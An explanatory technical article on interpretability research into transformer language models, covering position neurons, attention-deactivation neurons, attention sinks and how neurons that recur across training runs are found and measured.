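# Position neurons and attention-deactivation neurons in transformer language models

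## What is a neuron in a transformer, and what would make one structural?

A transformer language model is a neural network that computes, at every point in a text, how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. Most of the computing is done by attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and neurons, which process the information that has arrived at each token. Most of the neurons that researchers have explained respond to something in the text, such as a particular word or a topic. Among the exceptions are position neurons, which respond to where a token is in the sequence regardless of what the text says, and attention-deactivation neurons, which switch attention heads off. Researchers have reported both kinds among the neurons that reappear when a model is retrained from a different random start. The reason may be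 the design of the transformer, which all such models share.

### Neurons and the residual stream

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length runs from several hundred in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running vector at each token the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything earlier layers have added to it. Each layer reads from the stream through a matrix of weights and writes back by addition. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so a component in layer 4 can directly affect one in layer 5 or layer 20. Multiplying the earlier component's output weights by the later component's input weights shows how strongly the two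 connect, without running the model on any text.

Attention layers alternate with MLP layers (for "multi-layer perceptron"; "feed-forward layer" is another name). An MLP layer is a row of neurons working side by side. Each neuron has input weights w_in, a bias b and output weights w_out, and it computes a single number:

activation = σ(w_in · x + b)

Here x is the residual stream at one token, rescaled to a standard size. The product w_in · x is large when x points in the same direction as w_in, and the bias sets how close the match must be before the neuron responds. The function σ is a fixed curve that suppresses negative inputs. Meta's OPT models use ReLU, which turns every negative input into zero, while OpenAI's GPT-2 uses a smoother curve called GELU. The neuron then adds activation × w_out to the residual stream at the same token. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) point out in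 *Neurons in Large Language Models* that we can therefore study a neuron by finding out either when it activates or what its update does to the stream. GPT-2 medium, with a few hundred million parameters, has 98,304 neurons.

A neuron's only input is the vector at its own token, so it can depend on position only if that vector already contains position information. The arithmetic also gives a reason to study single neurons. The residual stream has no preferred axes, because rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The neurons in an MLP layer can't be rotated this way, because σ acts on each one separately. This gives some reason to expect that individual neurons, and not just arbitrary mixtures of them, correspond to meaningful properties.

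### Attention heads

An attention head works on pairs of tokens. Call the token that receives information the destination d and a token that supplies it the source s, with residual streams r_d and r_s. The head has four weight matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, and from the first three it computes a query, a key and a value:

q_d = W_Q r_d,  k_s = W_K r_s,  v_s = W_V r_s

The score of a source is the dot product of the query with its key, divided by the square root of their length d_h:

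S_ds = q_d · k_s / √d_h

A causal mask then sets the score of every token after d to minus infinity, since a model that learns to predict the next token must not have access to it. The softmax function turns the remaining scores into weights, and the head adds its output o_d to the residual stream at d:

A_ds = exp(S_ds) / Σ exp(S_dt), summing over all tokens t up to and including d

o_d = W_O Σ A_ds v_s

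Queries and keys determine where information comes from, while W_V and W_O determine what information moves and in what form. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable. A neuron can therefore change a head's attention without changing the content the head carries.

A head's softmax weights are all positive and sum to one. Suppose a head can attend to four tokens and none of them is relevant. If all four scores are −10, each token gets a weight of one quarter, just as it would if all four were +10, because only the differences between scores matter. Giving every token a low score therefore cannot turn the head off. Its output is small only if the values of the tokens it attends to contribute little or cancel out.

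### The BOS token and the attention sink

In many models, every input starts with a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, a special marker that stands for no text. Because of the causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, with a weight of exactly one. Its vectors in every layer therefore depend only on its own initial vector, as Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) note in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. When the first token is BOS, those vectors are the same for every prompt, and they are available to every later token.

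Heads in trained models put a great deal of attention on this spot. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) coined the term "attention sink" for a token that receives much attention although its content matters little. They came across the phenomenon while trying to save memory. When they let Llama-2-13B keep only the latest 1,024 tokens of a long book, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) rose to 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens together with the latest 1,020 brought it down to 5.40. Perplexity was still only 5.60 when they replaced those four tokens with line breaks, so the content of the opening tokens hardly mattered as long as some tokens were there.

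Gu and colleagues reached a similar result in a different way. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30 percent of its attention on average. In LLaMA3-8B, 99 percent of heads met this threshold on natural text, and 91 percent did on sequences of random tokens.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that models trained without a BOS token still formed a sink at the first token, though a slightly weaker one. When training had always put BOS first, removing it afterwards removed the sink. A model can evidently tie the sink to either a position or a particular token, depending on what was reliable in training.

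The content may matter somewhat. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, cites work that treats the sink as an implicit no-op, a way for a head to do nothing, but it also cites more recent work arguing that the sink encodes global information that shapes the output.

### How position gets into the model

Without the mask, attention as described so far does not use token order. In *Position Encoding in Transformers*, Li (2026) states this as an identity in which shuffling the input tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way but leaves them otherwise unchanged. Designers deal with this in three broad ways.

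Absolute encoding adds a vector p_i for position i to the token's initial vector e(x_i), so the stream starts as e(x_i) + p_i. The original transformer built p_i from sine and cosine waves, while GPT-2 and OPT learn one vector per position.

Rotary encoding changes the queries and keys and adds nothing to the residual stream. It rotates the query at position m by an angle mθ and the key at position n by nθ, using a different θ for each pair of coordinates. Their dot product depends on position only through the difference n − m, so the score reflects the distance between the two tokens and not their absolute positions.

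The third option is to supply no encoding. The causal mask still treats positions unequally, since the fifth token can attend to five tokens and the five-hundredth to five hundred. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) reports that a token's absolute position can be estimated from these models' internal vectors, and conjectures that the mask is the cause. The effect did not appear in models with bidirectional attention.

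Rotary encoding is now the standard choice, according to *LeRoPE* (2026), but models are starting to leave it out of some layers. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) lists Command R7B and SmolLM3 as examples, and *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trend in models that mix full attention with local layers that need less compute, such as the recent Kimi K3. Findings about position neurons may not generalize to either design, because much of the evidence comes from GPT-2 and OPT, where absolute position is in the residual stream from the start and a neuron only has to read it.

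### What it means for networks to be alike

The idea that separately trained networks end up with the same parts comes from work on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", which they called universality. They defined a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, often simply a single neuron, and a circuit as a set of features together with the weights that connect them. They had seen neurons that detect curves in four well-known vision networks of different design, but called their evidence anecdotal. They also warned that features can be highly correlated and still differ in important ways, as a detector of fur and a detector of dogs' bodies would. They thought that if universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table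 of features and consult it for each new model, but that if it mostly failed, researchers would have to study each important model separately.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) studied this question in language models. They compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The researchers hoped that neurons with a close match in the other models (universal neurons) would be easier to interpret, but only a few percent of neurons had such a match.

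Their paper also separates four levels at which two networks can resemble each other:

- **Functional:** they give the same outputs for the same inputs, for instance the same predictions of the next token.
- **Algorithmic:** they reach those outputs by the same steps. Two transformers that both sort lists correctly might or might not use the same sorting procedure.
- **Representational:** their internal vectors contain the same information. Gurnee and colleagues' own example is whether every network represents absolute position.
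- **Implementation:** individual components, such as single neurons or heads, take on the same specialized jobs.

All four are matters of degree, and a resemblance at one level may not extend to the next. For example, every transformer might represent position, but only some might have neurons devoted to it, while the rest spread the same information over many units. Evidence that a model represents a token's position is therefore not evidence that it contains a position neuron.

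### Structural units, and neurons that act

Gurnee and colleagues found universal neurons in GPT-2, including one that activates when the previous token contains a comma and another that activates in medical text such as research abstracts. Both are semantic in a broad sense, because they represent something in the text. A structural neuron is one whose role concerns position or the workings of the network itself. The clearest example is a position neuron, whose activation at the fortieth token is much the same in a recipe as in a medical abstract.

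Neurons that respond to position regardless of the text do not fit well with an influential account of MLP layers, which treats each layer as a memory. In this account, each neuron's input weights match a pattern in the text and its output weights favor certain next words. Voita and colleagues argue that position neurons show that MLP layers have other uses too.

Neurons also differ in what they are for. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) observed that the units inside a model can represent properties of the input or intermediate pieces of knowledge, but can also be actions, more like motor neurons than sensory neurons. Gurnee and colleagues adopted the comparison. Some neurons, such as the comma neuron, are easiest to understand through their input weights and the conditions that activate them. Others make sense only through their output weights and the later component those weights affect.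 For example, one neuron in GPT-2 medium raises the probability of years (numbers between 1700 and 2050), and an attention-deactivation neuron makes a head in a later layer attend more to BOS, which reduces the head's output.

The distinction between representing and acting is separate from the one between semantic and structural. The year neuron and the deactivation neuron both act, but the year neuron is semantic because it affects the choice of words, while the deactivation neuron is structural because it affects an attention head. A deactivation neuron could still depend on the text, responding to a word or phrase by shutting down a head that isn't useful there. Its input would be semantic and its output structural, so a researcher who looked only at what activates it would misclassify it. Every neuron has both an input and an output side, and "representing" and "acting" name the side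 that explains it better.

### Three possible answers

One possible reason structural neurons appear is that the architecture requires them. Softmax weights must sum to one, the mask treats the first token differently from the others, and attention by itself ignores token order. Perhaps any transformer that trains successfully has to develop neurons that handle these properties. If so, structural neurons should appear whatever the training data, and disappear when a designer removes the part of the architecture that makes them necessary.

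A second possibility is that the architecture makes a function necessary but doesn't determine which components perform it. Neurons would be convenient for this, but an attention head's own weights or the position vectors could perform the function instead. We would then expect models to represent and compute similar things, but to differ in whether they use particular neurons to do so.

The third is that the neurons reflect regularities in language and have little to do with the architecture. For example, documents open with titles and greetings, and a neuron that seems to track early positions might exist because of that. The usual way of preparing training data weakens this particular explanation. As Gu and colleagues describe, developers join documents end to end and cut the result into pieces of equal length, so the first position in a piece may fall anywhere in a document. Other regularities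 could still play a part, especially in determining when a head has nothing useful to do.

The answer may differ between position neurons and deactivation neurons. Recurrence across random seeds can't settle it for either kind, because models that differ only in their seed share the same architecture, training data and training procedure, and any of these could make a neuron recur.

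## How are neurons that recur across training runs found?

To find neurons that recur across training runs, Gurnee and colleagues ran the same text through every model and looked for pairs of neurons in different models that activate on the same tokens. Neurons can't be matched by their place in the layer, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the layer's output unchanged. The twelfth neuron in one model therefore has no special relation to the twelfth neuron in another.

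### Excess correlation

The main comparison used five GPT-2 medium models, labeled a to e, deliberately chosen to differ only in their seed. If few neurons match under these most favorable conditions, even fewer should match between models that differ in more than the seed.

The text consisted of 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of documents, in passages of 512 tokens. For each neuron i in model a and each neuron j in another model, the researchers computed the Pearson correlation of the two neurons' activations over all these tokens:

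ρ_ij = E[(v_i − μ_i)(v_j − μ_j)] / (σ_i σ_j)

Here v is a neuron's activation at a token, μ its average and σ its standard deviation. The correlation is 1 if the two activations rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation. Two GPT-2 medium models have almost ten billion pairs of neurons between them, so the researchers kept running totals as the models processed the text instead of storing the activations. For each neuron in model a, they then took its highest correlation with any neuron in model b, and repeated this with models c, d and e.

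A high best match can be misleading. The best of 98,304 candidates may look good by luck. Also, if a layer as a whole contains some piece of information, many arbitrary mixtures of its neurons will correlate with that information, even if no single neuron specializes in it. To allow for this, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the activations of each layer in the other model by a matrix of random numbers, which approximately rotates the layer. The rotated layer contains much the same information, but each of its units is now a random mixture of neurons. They found the best match among these mixtures too, and subtracted it. The result, averaged over the four other models, is the neuron's excess correlation:

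ϱ_i = ¼ Σ_m (max_j ρ_ij − max_j ρ̄_ij)

The sum runs over models b to e, and ρ̄ is the correlation with a unit of the rotated layers. Suppose a neuron's best matches in the four models have correlations of 0.82, 0.79, 0.85 and 0.80, which average 0.815, and its best matches in the rotated layers average 0.25. Its excess correlation is then 0.815 − 0.25 = 0.565. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, but acknowledged that no principled threshold exists.

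Some details of the procedure matter especially for structural neurons. The researchers left BOS tokens out of the correlations, so a neuron's activity at BOS doesn't count toward its match. They also compared position neurons over only the first 512 positions, although these models can read 1,024 tokens. Subtracting the baseline can also exclude a neuron that has an excellent counterpart. For example, a neuron with an average best match of 0.95 and a baseline of 0.50 has an excess of 0.45 and fails the test. This could happen to any neuron whose signal is so strong in its layer that random mixtures also pick it up, and position might be such a signal in the early layers of GPT-2.

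### How many neurons pass, and what they are like

In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in model a passed, or about 1.3 percent (the paper also gives 1.23 percent, which doesn't quite match the count). The share was 4.16 percent in GPT-2 small and 1.26 percent in Pythia-160M, an open model built for research. Gurnee and colleagues suggested that larger models might have fewer universal neurons, but left the question open. Size can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M both have 36,864 neurons, yet their shares differ by a factor of about three. The two models also differ in training data, in position encoding (absolute in GPT-2, rotary in Pythia) and in whether training used dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero.

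The matches seem reliable, because a neuron with a close counterpart in one retrained model usually has one in all four. For the average neuron, the correlation with its best match was only 0.049 higher in the most similar model than in the least similar one. For universal neurons, the gap was 0.105. Counterparts also tend to be at a similar depth, although the search covered every layer.

Universal neurons tend to have large weights. Training penalized large weights (a technique called weight decay), so these neurons presumably improve predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Universal neurons also have strongly negative biases, which make them inactive on most tokens and occasionally very active, as we would expect of a neuron that detects one specific thing. The activations of other neurons, measured before the function σ, roughly follow a bell curve.

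Gurnee and colleagues sorted the universal neurons into families using several hundred automated tests. Each test measured how much of the variation in a neuron's activation a simple label, such as "contains a digit", explained. In the most common family, each neuron responds to a particular word or part of a word. This family includes neurons for 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet. Other families respond to the previous token, to grammatical features such as plurals and negation, to topics or places, or to absolute position. Attention-deactivation neurons are not among these families because the researchers found them by examining weights, so the counts above don't establish that those neurons recur.

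### Near-duplicates within one model

Many universal neurons also seem to have copies within the same model. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found 105 neurons that respond to the BOS token. This seems wasteful, since one neuron with larger output weights could have the same effect as several.

The researchers considered five explanations for the copies. Weight decay penalizes the squares of weights, so it favors two output weights of 1 over a single weight of 2, which may encourage a model to spread a job over several neurons. Dropout can also encourage redundancy, but in these models it acted on the output of the whole MLP layer, not on single neurons. Some copies might be left over from earlier in training, when they were useful. Others might behave alike only on common inputs and respond to different rare ones. Finally, the copies might form an ensemble whose separate errors partly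 cancel. When the researchers compared weights, they found very few literal duplicates, which they took as support for the last two explanations.

The number of distinct functions that recur may be well below the count of 1,253 universal neurons, because the matching rule allows several near-duplicate neurons in model a to share one counterpart in model b. For example, all 105 BOS neurons could count as universal even if the other models had only a few each.

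### Larger models and other families

The method is hard to extend to other model families because they divide text into tokens differently, and to large models because they require a lot of computation. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) did both in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They compared models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, with between about 100 million and 30 billion parameters, on roughly 10 million tokens of the Pile. To align two models, they kept only the token boundaries that both models share and averaged each neuron's activations over each resulting stretch of text.

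Dravid and colleagues also match neurons differently, pairing two neurons if each is the other's best match by correlation. This rules out many-to-one matches but sets no minimum correlation. To check that the pairs weren't due to chance, they shuffled the token positions in one of the two models, which left only about 20 to 100 matches. Untrained networks also produced few matches.

In trained models, the number of matched neurons grew with the total number of neurons N roughly as N^α, with α between 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons would thus have three to five times as many matches, and matched neurons would make up a smaller share of the whole. The same trend appears when the models differ only in their seed. Dravid and colleagues compared two seeds of each of five small Pythia models, with these results:

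| Pythia model | Neurons | Matches after 1,000 training steps | Matches at end of training | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3,072 | 254 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31M | 6,144 | 630 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70M | 12,288 | 417 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160M | 36,864 | 5,192 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410M | 98,304 | 9,770 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

For Pythia-160M, the share is nearly seven times the 1.26 percent that Gurnee and colleagues found. The two figures aren't comparable because the rules behind them differ too much, and neither is the true number of recurring neurons. The trend with model size is more informative because it comes from applying one rule to every model.

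Dravid and colleagues explain the trend as competition for space. A model has more features to represent than it has neurons, and some features are more useful than others. Suppose the feature of rank r has importance proportional to r^−β, with β greater than 1. Let s_r be the isolation of that feature, meaning the share of variance it contributes to its best neuron divided by the share from everything else. The model then distributes a limited budget of isolation so as to maximize

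Σ w_r log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN

where w_r is the importance of the feature and κ is a constant. The logarithm means that making a clean feature cleaner brings less and less benefit. In the best solution, only the most important features get a neuron largely to themselves, and their number grows as N^(1/β). The measured values of α correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2.

The theory also predicts that if two models each have a neuron that isolates the same feature equally well, the correlation between the two neurons will be s/(1 + s), which is 0.5 when s is 1 and 0.8 when s is 4. Neurons that mix many features do so differently in each model, so they have no good match.

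In this account, features are patterns in the training data, and models share them because they learn from similar data. But the mathematics doesn't depend on where a feature's importance comes from. If the transformer architecture made some signal useful to every model, that signal would also rank high and get its own neuron. So the theory can explain why a neuron recurs, but it doesn't show whether language or architecture is responsible.

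### When the matches appear during training

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied the excess-correlation test to five GPT-2 small models at three points in training, using 5 million tokens. They found that 4.74 percent of neurons were universal after 100,000 steps, 5.56 percent after 200,000 and 5.71 percent after 300,000. More than 80 percent of the neurons universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one, rising to more than 90 percent in the last two layers.

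The cut-off mattered far more than the stage of training. At 300,000 steps, a cut-off of 0.4 gave 11.33 percent and one of 0.6 gave 2.41 percent. The figures are also higher than the 4.16 percent that Gurnee and colleagues reported for GPT-2 small. One possible reason is that Nandan and colleagues applied the cut-off to each pair of models separately, so a neuron counted in any pair where it had a good match. Gurnee and colleagues first averaged over four models, so poor matches in some could pull a neuron below the cut-off despite a good match in another.

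A quarter of training was already over by the first of these checkpoints. The Pythia results of Dravid and colleagues start earlier in training and are less smooth. In the 410M model, the number of matches reached 9,770 after 1,000 steps, fell to 3,787 after 10,000 steps and had settled near 5,150 by step 25,000. The number changed in a similar way in the 160M model, but not in the 14M and 70M models.

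Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much next-token predictions differed between Pythia seeds. The predictions became more alike until about step 256, while the models were learning how common each word is. They then moved apart until about step 2,000, as the models began to use context, and after that slowly converged again. Perhaps many neurons match early in training because they reflect word frequencies, which are the same for every seed, and some of these matches disappear as each model learns to use context in its own way.

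The same two studies show that larger models agree more in their predictions across training runs, even though a smaller share of their neurons match one to one. Fehlauer and colleagues found that predictions reconverged faster in larger models, while the smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had started. The share of matched neurons falls from 16.8 percent in the 14M model to 5.3 percent in the 410M model.

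### Do recurring neurons matter more than others?

Nandan and colleagues tested this by ablation, setting neurons' outputs to zero and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. Removing all the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially, while they report that removing all the non-universal ones produced "minimal change".

This second result is hard to take at face value. At 300,000 steps, about 2,100 of the model's 36,864 neurons were universal, so the other group would have contained nearly 34,800. The paper doesn't mention matching the group sizes or explain how a model could lose 94 percent of its neurons with little effect. If it could, GPT-2 small would need hardly any of its MLP neurons, which would be more surprising than the paper's claims about universality. The result is also odd because universal neurons are inactive most of the time, so setting them to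 zero should usually change less than doing the same to the others. Perhaps the control group was smaller than the wording suggests. Until someone repeats the experiment with groups of known and equal size, the result supports the claim that universal neurons matter, but not any estimate of how much more they matter than the rest.

Dravid and colleagues ran a better-controlled version. They removed the 2,672 neurons in Pythia-160M that had a match in GPT-2, then compared this with removing 2,672 randomly chosen unmatched neurons, spread over the layers in the same proportions. They repeated the random choice five times. Removing the matched neurons raised perplexity much more. But the control did not equalize the size of the neurons' weights. If matched neurons have larger weights, as Gurnee and colleagues found for universal ones, removing them would raise perplexity more even if recurrence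 itself had no bearing on a neuron's importance.

We can't conclude anything about structural neurons specifically from either experiment. Nandan and colleagues found that universal neurons in the first layer had an especially large effect, but GPT-2's early layers contain both position neurons and many neurons that respond to single words.

### What matching activations leaves out

A search based on activations can miss neurons that have the same effect but respond to different inputs. Two models might each have a neuron that switches off a certain kind of attention head, but if one responds to punctuation and the other to the middle of long words, their activations would hardly correlate. To find the similarity, researchers would have to compare the neurons' output weights or the effects of removing them.

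Both matching rules look for the highest correlation, so they would not pair a neuron whose activation rises steadily with position with one whose activation falls steadily. Both neurons indicate where a token is, but their correlation would be close to −1. If such pairs are treated as matches, position neurons may recur more often than the counts suggest.

A model may also spread over several neurons what another model does with one. *SharedSAE* (2026) gives an extreme example from the residual stream. It paired individual coordinates of the stream across models by their best correlation, and the median correlation was only 0.14, as we would expect in a space without preferred axes. Yet with a single dictionary of learned features shared by all the models, features from one model could replace another's with only a small loss of predictive performance, although the outputs did move further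 from the originals. So models can have a good deal in common that comparing individual coordinates doesn't detect.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* followed models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through training and found that the overall algorithm for a task stayed the same even when different attention heads took over parts of it. Dravid and colleagues warn against treating matched neurons as a complete account of what models share.

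The evidence from large models is also incomplete for position neurons. Dravid and colleagues compared models trained from different seeds only up to 410 million parameters, and above that size they compared different model families. Matches between families are stronger evidence in one way, because they survive changes in training data and sometimes in position encoding. But two families may split text into tokens differently, so the fortieth token in one model may be the forty-third in another, which would weaken the correlation between their position neurons. The researchers described the matched neurons by asking a language model to name the concept shared by the 20 passages that activated each one most strongly. The passages that activate a position neuron share no such concept, so this procedure could easily overlook position neurons.

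## How do neurons track a token's absolute position?

A position neuron responds to a token's position rather than to any particular kind of text, so researchers find these neurons by checking whether position alone predicts when a neuron is active. Voita and colleagues did this for Meta's OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. While counting "dead" neurons, which never activated on a large and varied collection of text, they noticed other neurons that activated only at the first few positions, whatever the text.

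### Measuring dependence on position

Voita and colleagues gave the models texts of exactly 2,048 tokens from three very different sources: Wikipedia, a set of mathematics problems and a collection of computer code. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron's activation is either exactly zero or positive, and they recorded only which of the two it was. Let f_i be the share of texts in which a neuron is active at position i, and f the average of f_i over all T = 2,048 positions. The mutual information between activity and position is then

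I = (1/T) Σ [ f_i log(f_i / f) + (1 − f_i) log((1 − f_i) / (1 − f)) ]

where the sum runs over all positions and 0 log 0 counts as zero. The factor 1/T appears because every text is full length, which makes all positions equally common. The result is the amount by which knowing a token's position reduces our uncertainty about whether the neuron is active. It is zero if the neuron is active equally often at every position. Unlike a correlation, it doesn't depend on the shape of the relationship, so a neuron that switches on and off many times along the text can score as high as one that switches once.

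Voita and colleagues kept every neuron that scored above 0.05. They don't give the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms, some simple cases come out as follows:

| When the neuron is active | Mutual information | Above 0.05? |
|---|---|---|
| Always in one half of the positions, never in the other | 0.69 | Yes |
| 70% of the time in one half, 30% in the other | 0.08 | Yes |
| 60% of the time in one half, 40% in the other | 0.02 | No |
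| Only at the first 20 positions | 0.055 | Yes |
| Only at the first position | 0.004 | No |

In the first case f is 0.5. At a position where the neuron is always active, f_i is 1, so the first term is log(1/0.5) = 0.69 and the second is zero. Where it is never active, the two terms swap values. The average is therefore 0.69, which is the maximum score because the neuron is active half the time and the token's position fully determines whether it is active.

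Neurons that are active about half the time can pass the threshold easily. A neuron that is on for 70 percent of tokens in one half and 30 percent in the other passes, although something besides position evidently has a large effect on it. Rarely active neurons have more difficulty passing. A neuron active only at the first position depends completely on position, yet it fails by a wide margin. It is off at 2,047 of 2,048 positions, so there is little uncertainty about its activity for position to remove. A neuron that responds only to the opening of a text has to stay on for 18 positions to pass (12 if the logarithms are to base 2). The test therefore misses perfect first-token detectors, which matter for the attention sink, and probably some of the neurons that prompted the search.

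### Four patterns of activity

Voita and colleagues sorted the neurons that passed by plotting how often each was active at each position. Some oscillate, switching on and off repeatedly along the text. Others don't oscillate but are always active over some stretches and never active over others. Most of these switch once, at a certain position, so they can be called "threshold neurons." One-sided neurons reach only one of the two extremes. For example, one might never be active after position 1,000 but be active in only some texts before it. The remaining neurons depend on position but don't reach either extreme over any stretch, and they typically have lower scores.

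Each pattern has a strong and a weak version. In the first three, a strong neuron's frequency is exactly 0 or 1 over the relevant stretches, while a weak neuron's is only close to those values. A neuron that reaches neither extreme is strong if its frequency at one position predicts its frequency at the next well, so that its plot is a thin line rather than a thick band.

The strong patterns are the best evidence that a neuron responds to position itself. If a neuron is active at position 700 in every encyclopedia article, mathematics problem and program, the text doesn't affect whether it is active there. A neuron that is active at a position in only some texts is harder to interpret. It could combine position with something in the text, or it could respond only to a property of text that happens to change with position, such as repeated words, which become more common as a text goes on.

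The arithmetic of a neuron suggests how these patterns arise. If we leave out the rescaling of the residual stream and what attention has added to it, the input to a neuron in an early OPT layer is

w_in · e(x_i) + w_in · p_i + b

where e(x_i) is the token's vector and p_i the position's. The neuron can ignore the text if its input weights are nearly perpendicular to the differences between token vectors. A threshold neuron then needs w_in · p_i to rise or fall past −b once. An oscillating neuron needs it to cross that value many times, which is possible only if the learned position vectors swing back and forth along the direction w_in.

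### How ten neurons cover every position

A single on-off neuron gives little information about a token's position, but several together can locate it. In the second layer of the 125M model, Voita and colleagues found ten strongly oscillating neurons whose active ranges have similar shapes but are shifted relative to one another. The shifts are so regular that together the ten neurons cover all positions, and none is redundant.

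Shifted copies of the same on-off pattern can together narrow down a token's position. Suppose each of ten neurons is on for 100 tokens and off for the next 100, and each starts ten tokens after the one before. Only the first neuron is on at position 5, the first two are on at position 15, and all but the first are on at position 105. Knowing which neurons are on thus locates a token to within ten positions in the 200-token cycle. This doesn't distinguish position 5 from position 205, but a few threshold neurons would. Voita and colleagues think the smaller OPT models combine the two types in this way and can work out absolute position "rather accurately", but they infer this from the plots. They did not try to read position off the neurons, or remove some of them to see whether predictions suffer, so "redundant" here refers only to the ranges covered.

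*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar arrangement in a larger and newer model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and did test its effect. The study examined how the model decides when to start a new line in text wrapped to a fixed width. Ten features track how many characters the current line contains. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters, another between about 45 and 65, and the ranges widen as the count grows. The researchers compare these features to place cells, neurons in animal brains that are active when the animal is in a particular location. When the researchers replaced the model's representation of the count with the average for a different count, the model broke the line in a different place.

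The parallel with OPT is limited. These features are not neurons but directions that a separate learning procedure extracted from the model's activations, and a character count depends on the text because it restarts at every line break. But the study suggests why overlapping ranges might be a good way to represent any long scale. A separate dimension for every value would use up too much of the residual stream, while a single dimension would not keep neighboring values distinct enough. A model can instead represent the scale as a curve in a few dimensions (six captured most of the variation here), with each feature covering a stretch of the curve. If the same reasoning applies to absolute position, the cooperation among OPT's neurons might have more to do with representing a long scale than with anything specific to transformers.

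### Larger models and longer training

Oscillating neurons are the most common type of position neuron in the OPT models below 6.7 billion parameters, but they are absent from the larger models. Between 13 and 66 billion parameters, threshold neurons disappear too, and one-sided neurons become more common. All these models receive absolute position in the same way, so Voita and colleagues suggest that larger models learn to rely on something more meaningful than a token's exact position.

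The mutual-information test could produce part of this trend by itself. A neuron that is active on fewer than about 0.9 percent of tokens can't reach the 0.05 threshold, even if its activity depends entirely on position, and Voita and colleagues found that neurons in larger models are active less often, at least in the first half of the network. Suppose a large model had 128 neurons, each active on a different range of 16 of the 2,048 positions. Together they would represent position more precisely than the small models do, but each would fail the test. This can't explain why the neurons that are active over long stretches disappear, but larger models might track position in ways the test doesn't detect.

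Training length also matters. Voita and colleagues trained 125M-parameter models on a smaller collection of web text, with 3 billion tokens instead of OPT's 180 billion. After 50,000 and 150,000 batches, the models had strong position neurons but no oscillating ones, which appeared only in the model trained for 300,000 batches. Oscillating neurons may take longer to appear because the position vectors first have to develop the back-and-forth structure these neurons respond to, though nobody tested this explanation. The delay also complicates the comparison between model sizes, because developers often train larger models on larger batches, and so with fewer updates for the same amount of text. If Meta did this for OPT, the largest models may lack oscillating neurons partly because they had fewer updates.

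In OPT, the number of position neurons rises and falls twice, once in the first third of the layers and again in the rest, where their positional patterns are weaker. Voita and colleagues also found most of the neurons that detect single words and short phrases in the first third. They hypothesize that the model uses position in these early layers to recognize such local patterns, and in later layers to use longer contexts.

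The 350M OPT model rescales the residual stream after each attention and MLP layer, whereas the other OPT models do so before. It has no dead neurons, and unlike those in the other models, its early neurons don't specialize in a few words. But it does have position neurons, so they seem less sensitive to this design choice than the word detectors are.

### Do the same position neurons recur?

Gurnee and colleagues applied the mutual-information test to GPT-2 and found neurons with a similar variety of patterns, mostly in the first three layers. They show 20 of these neurons from one GPT-2 small model that also passed their test for universality (excess correlation above 0.5). So position neurons have appeared in two model families from different developers, and at least some have close counterparts in models that differ only in their random seed. The models that Voita and colleagues trained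 themselves add a little evidence, since the longest-trained one developed oscillating neurons on different training data from the original OPT-125M.

These 20 neurons are only examples. About 1,500 neurons in that GPT-2 model are universal, but Gurnee and colleagues don't report how many of these are position neurons or how many position neurons are not universal. The proportion of position neurons that recur is therefore unknown.

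A high correlation between two position neurons is also less surprising than one between two neurons that respond to text. Text varies in many ways, so two neurons that respond to the same medical passages have a good deal in common. Position is a single quantity with the same values in every model. Suppose one neuron is on up to position 200 of a 512-token passage, and a neuron in another model is on up to position 256. They differ over 56 positions, but their correlation is still 0.80. If each model has a handful of threshold neurons with different cut-offs, close matches are likely even if no two models share a cut-off. Such a match is good evidence that both models devote neurons to position, but weaker evidence that they have learned the same neuron.

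Matching can also underestimate recurrence. Two neurons that oscillate with the same cycle, each on for half of it, have zero correlation if one lags the other by a quarter of a cycle. So two models could have teams of the same kind even if some of their neurons have no good match.

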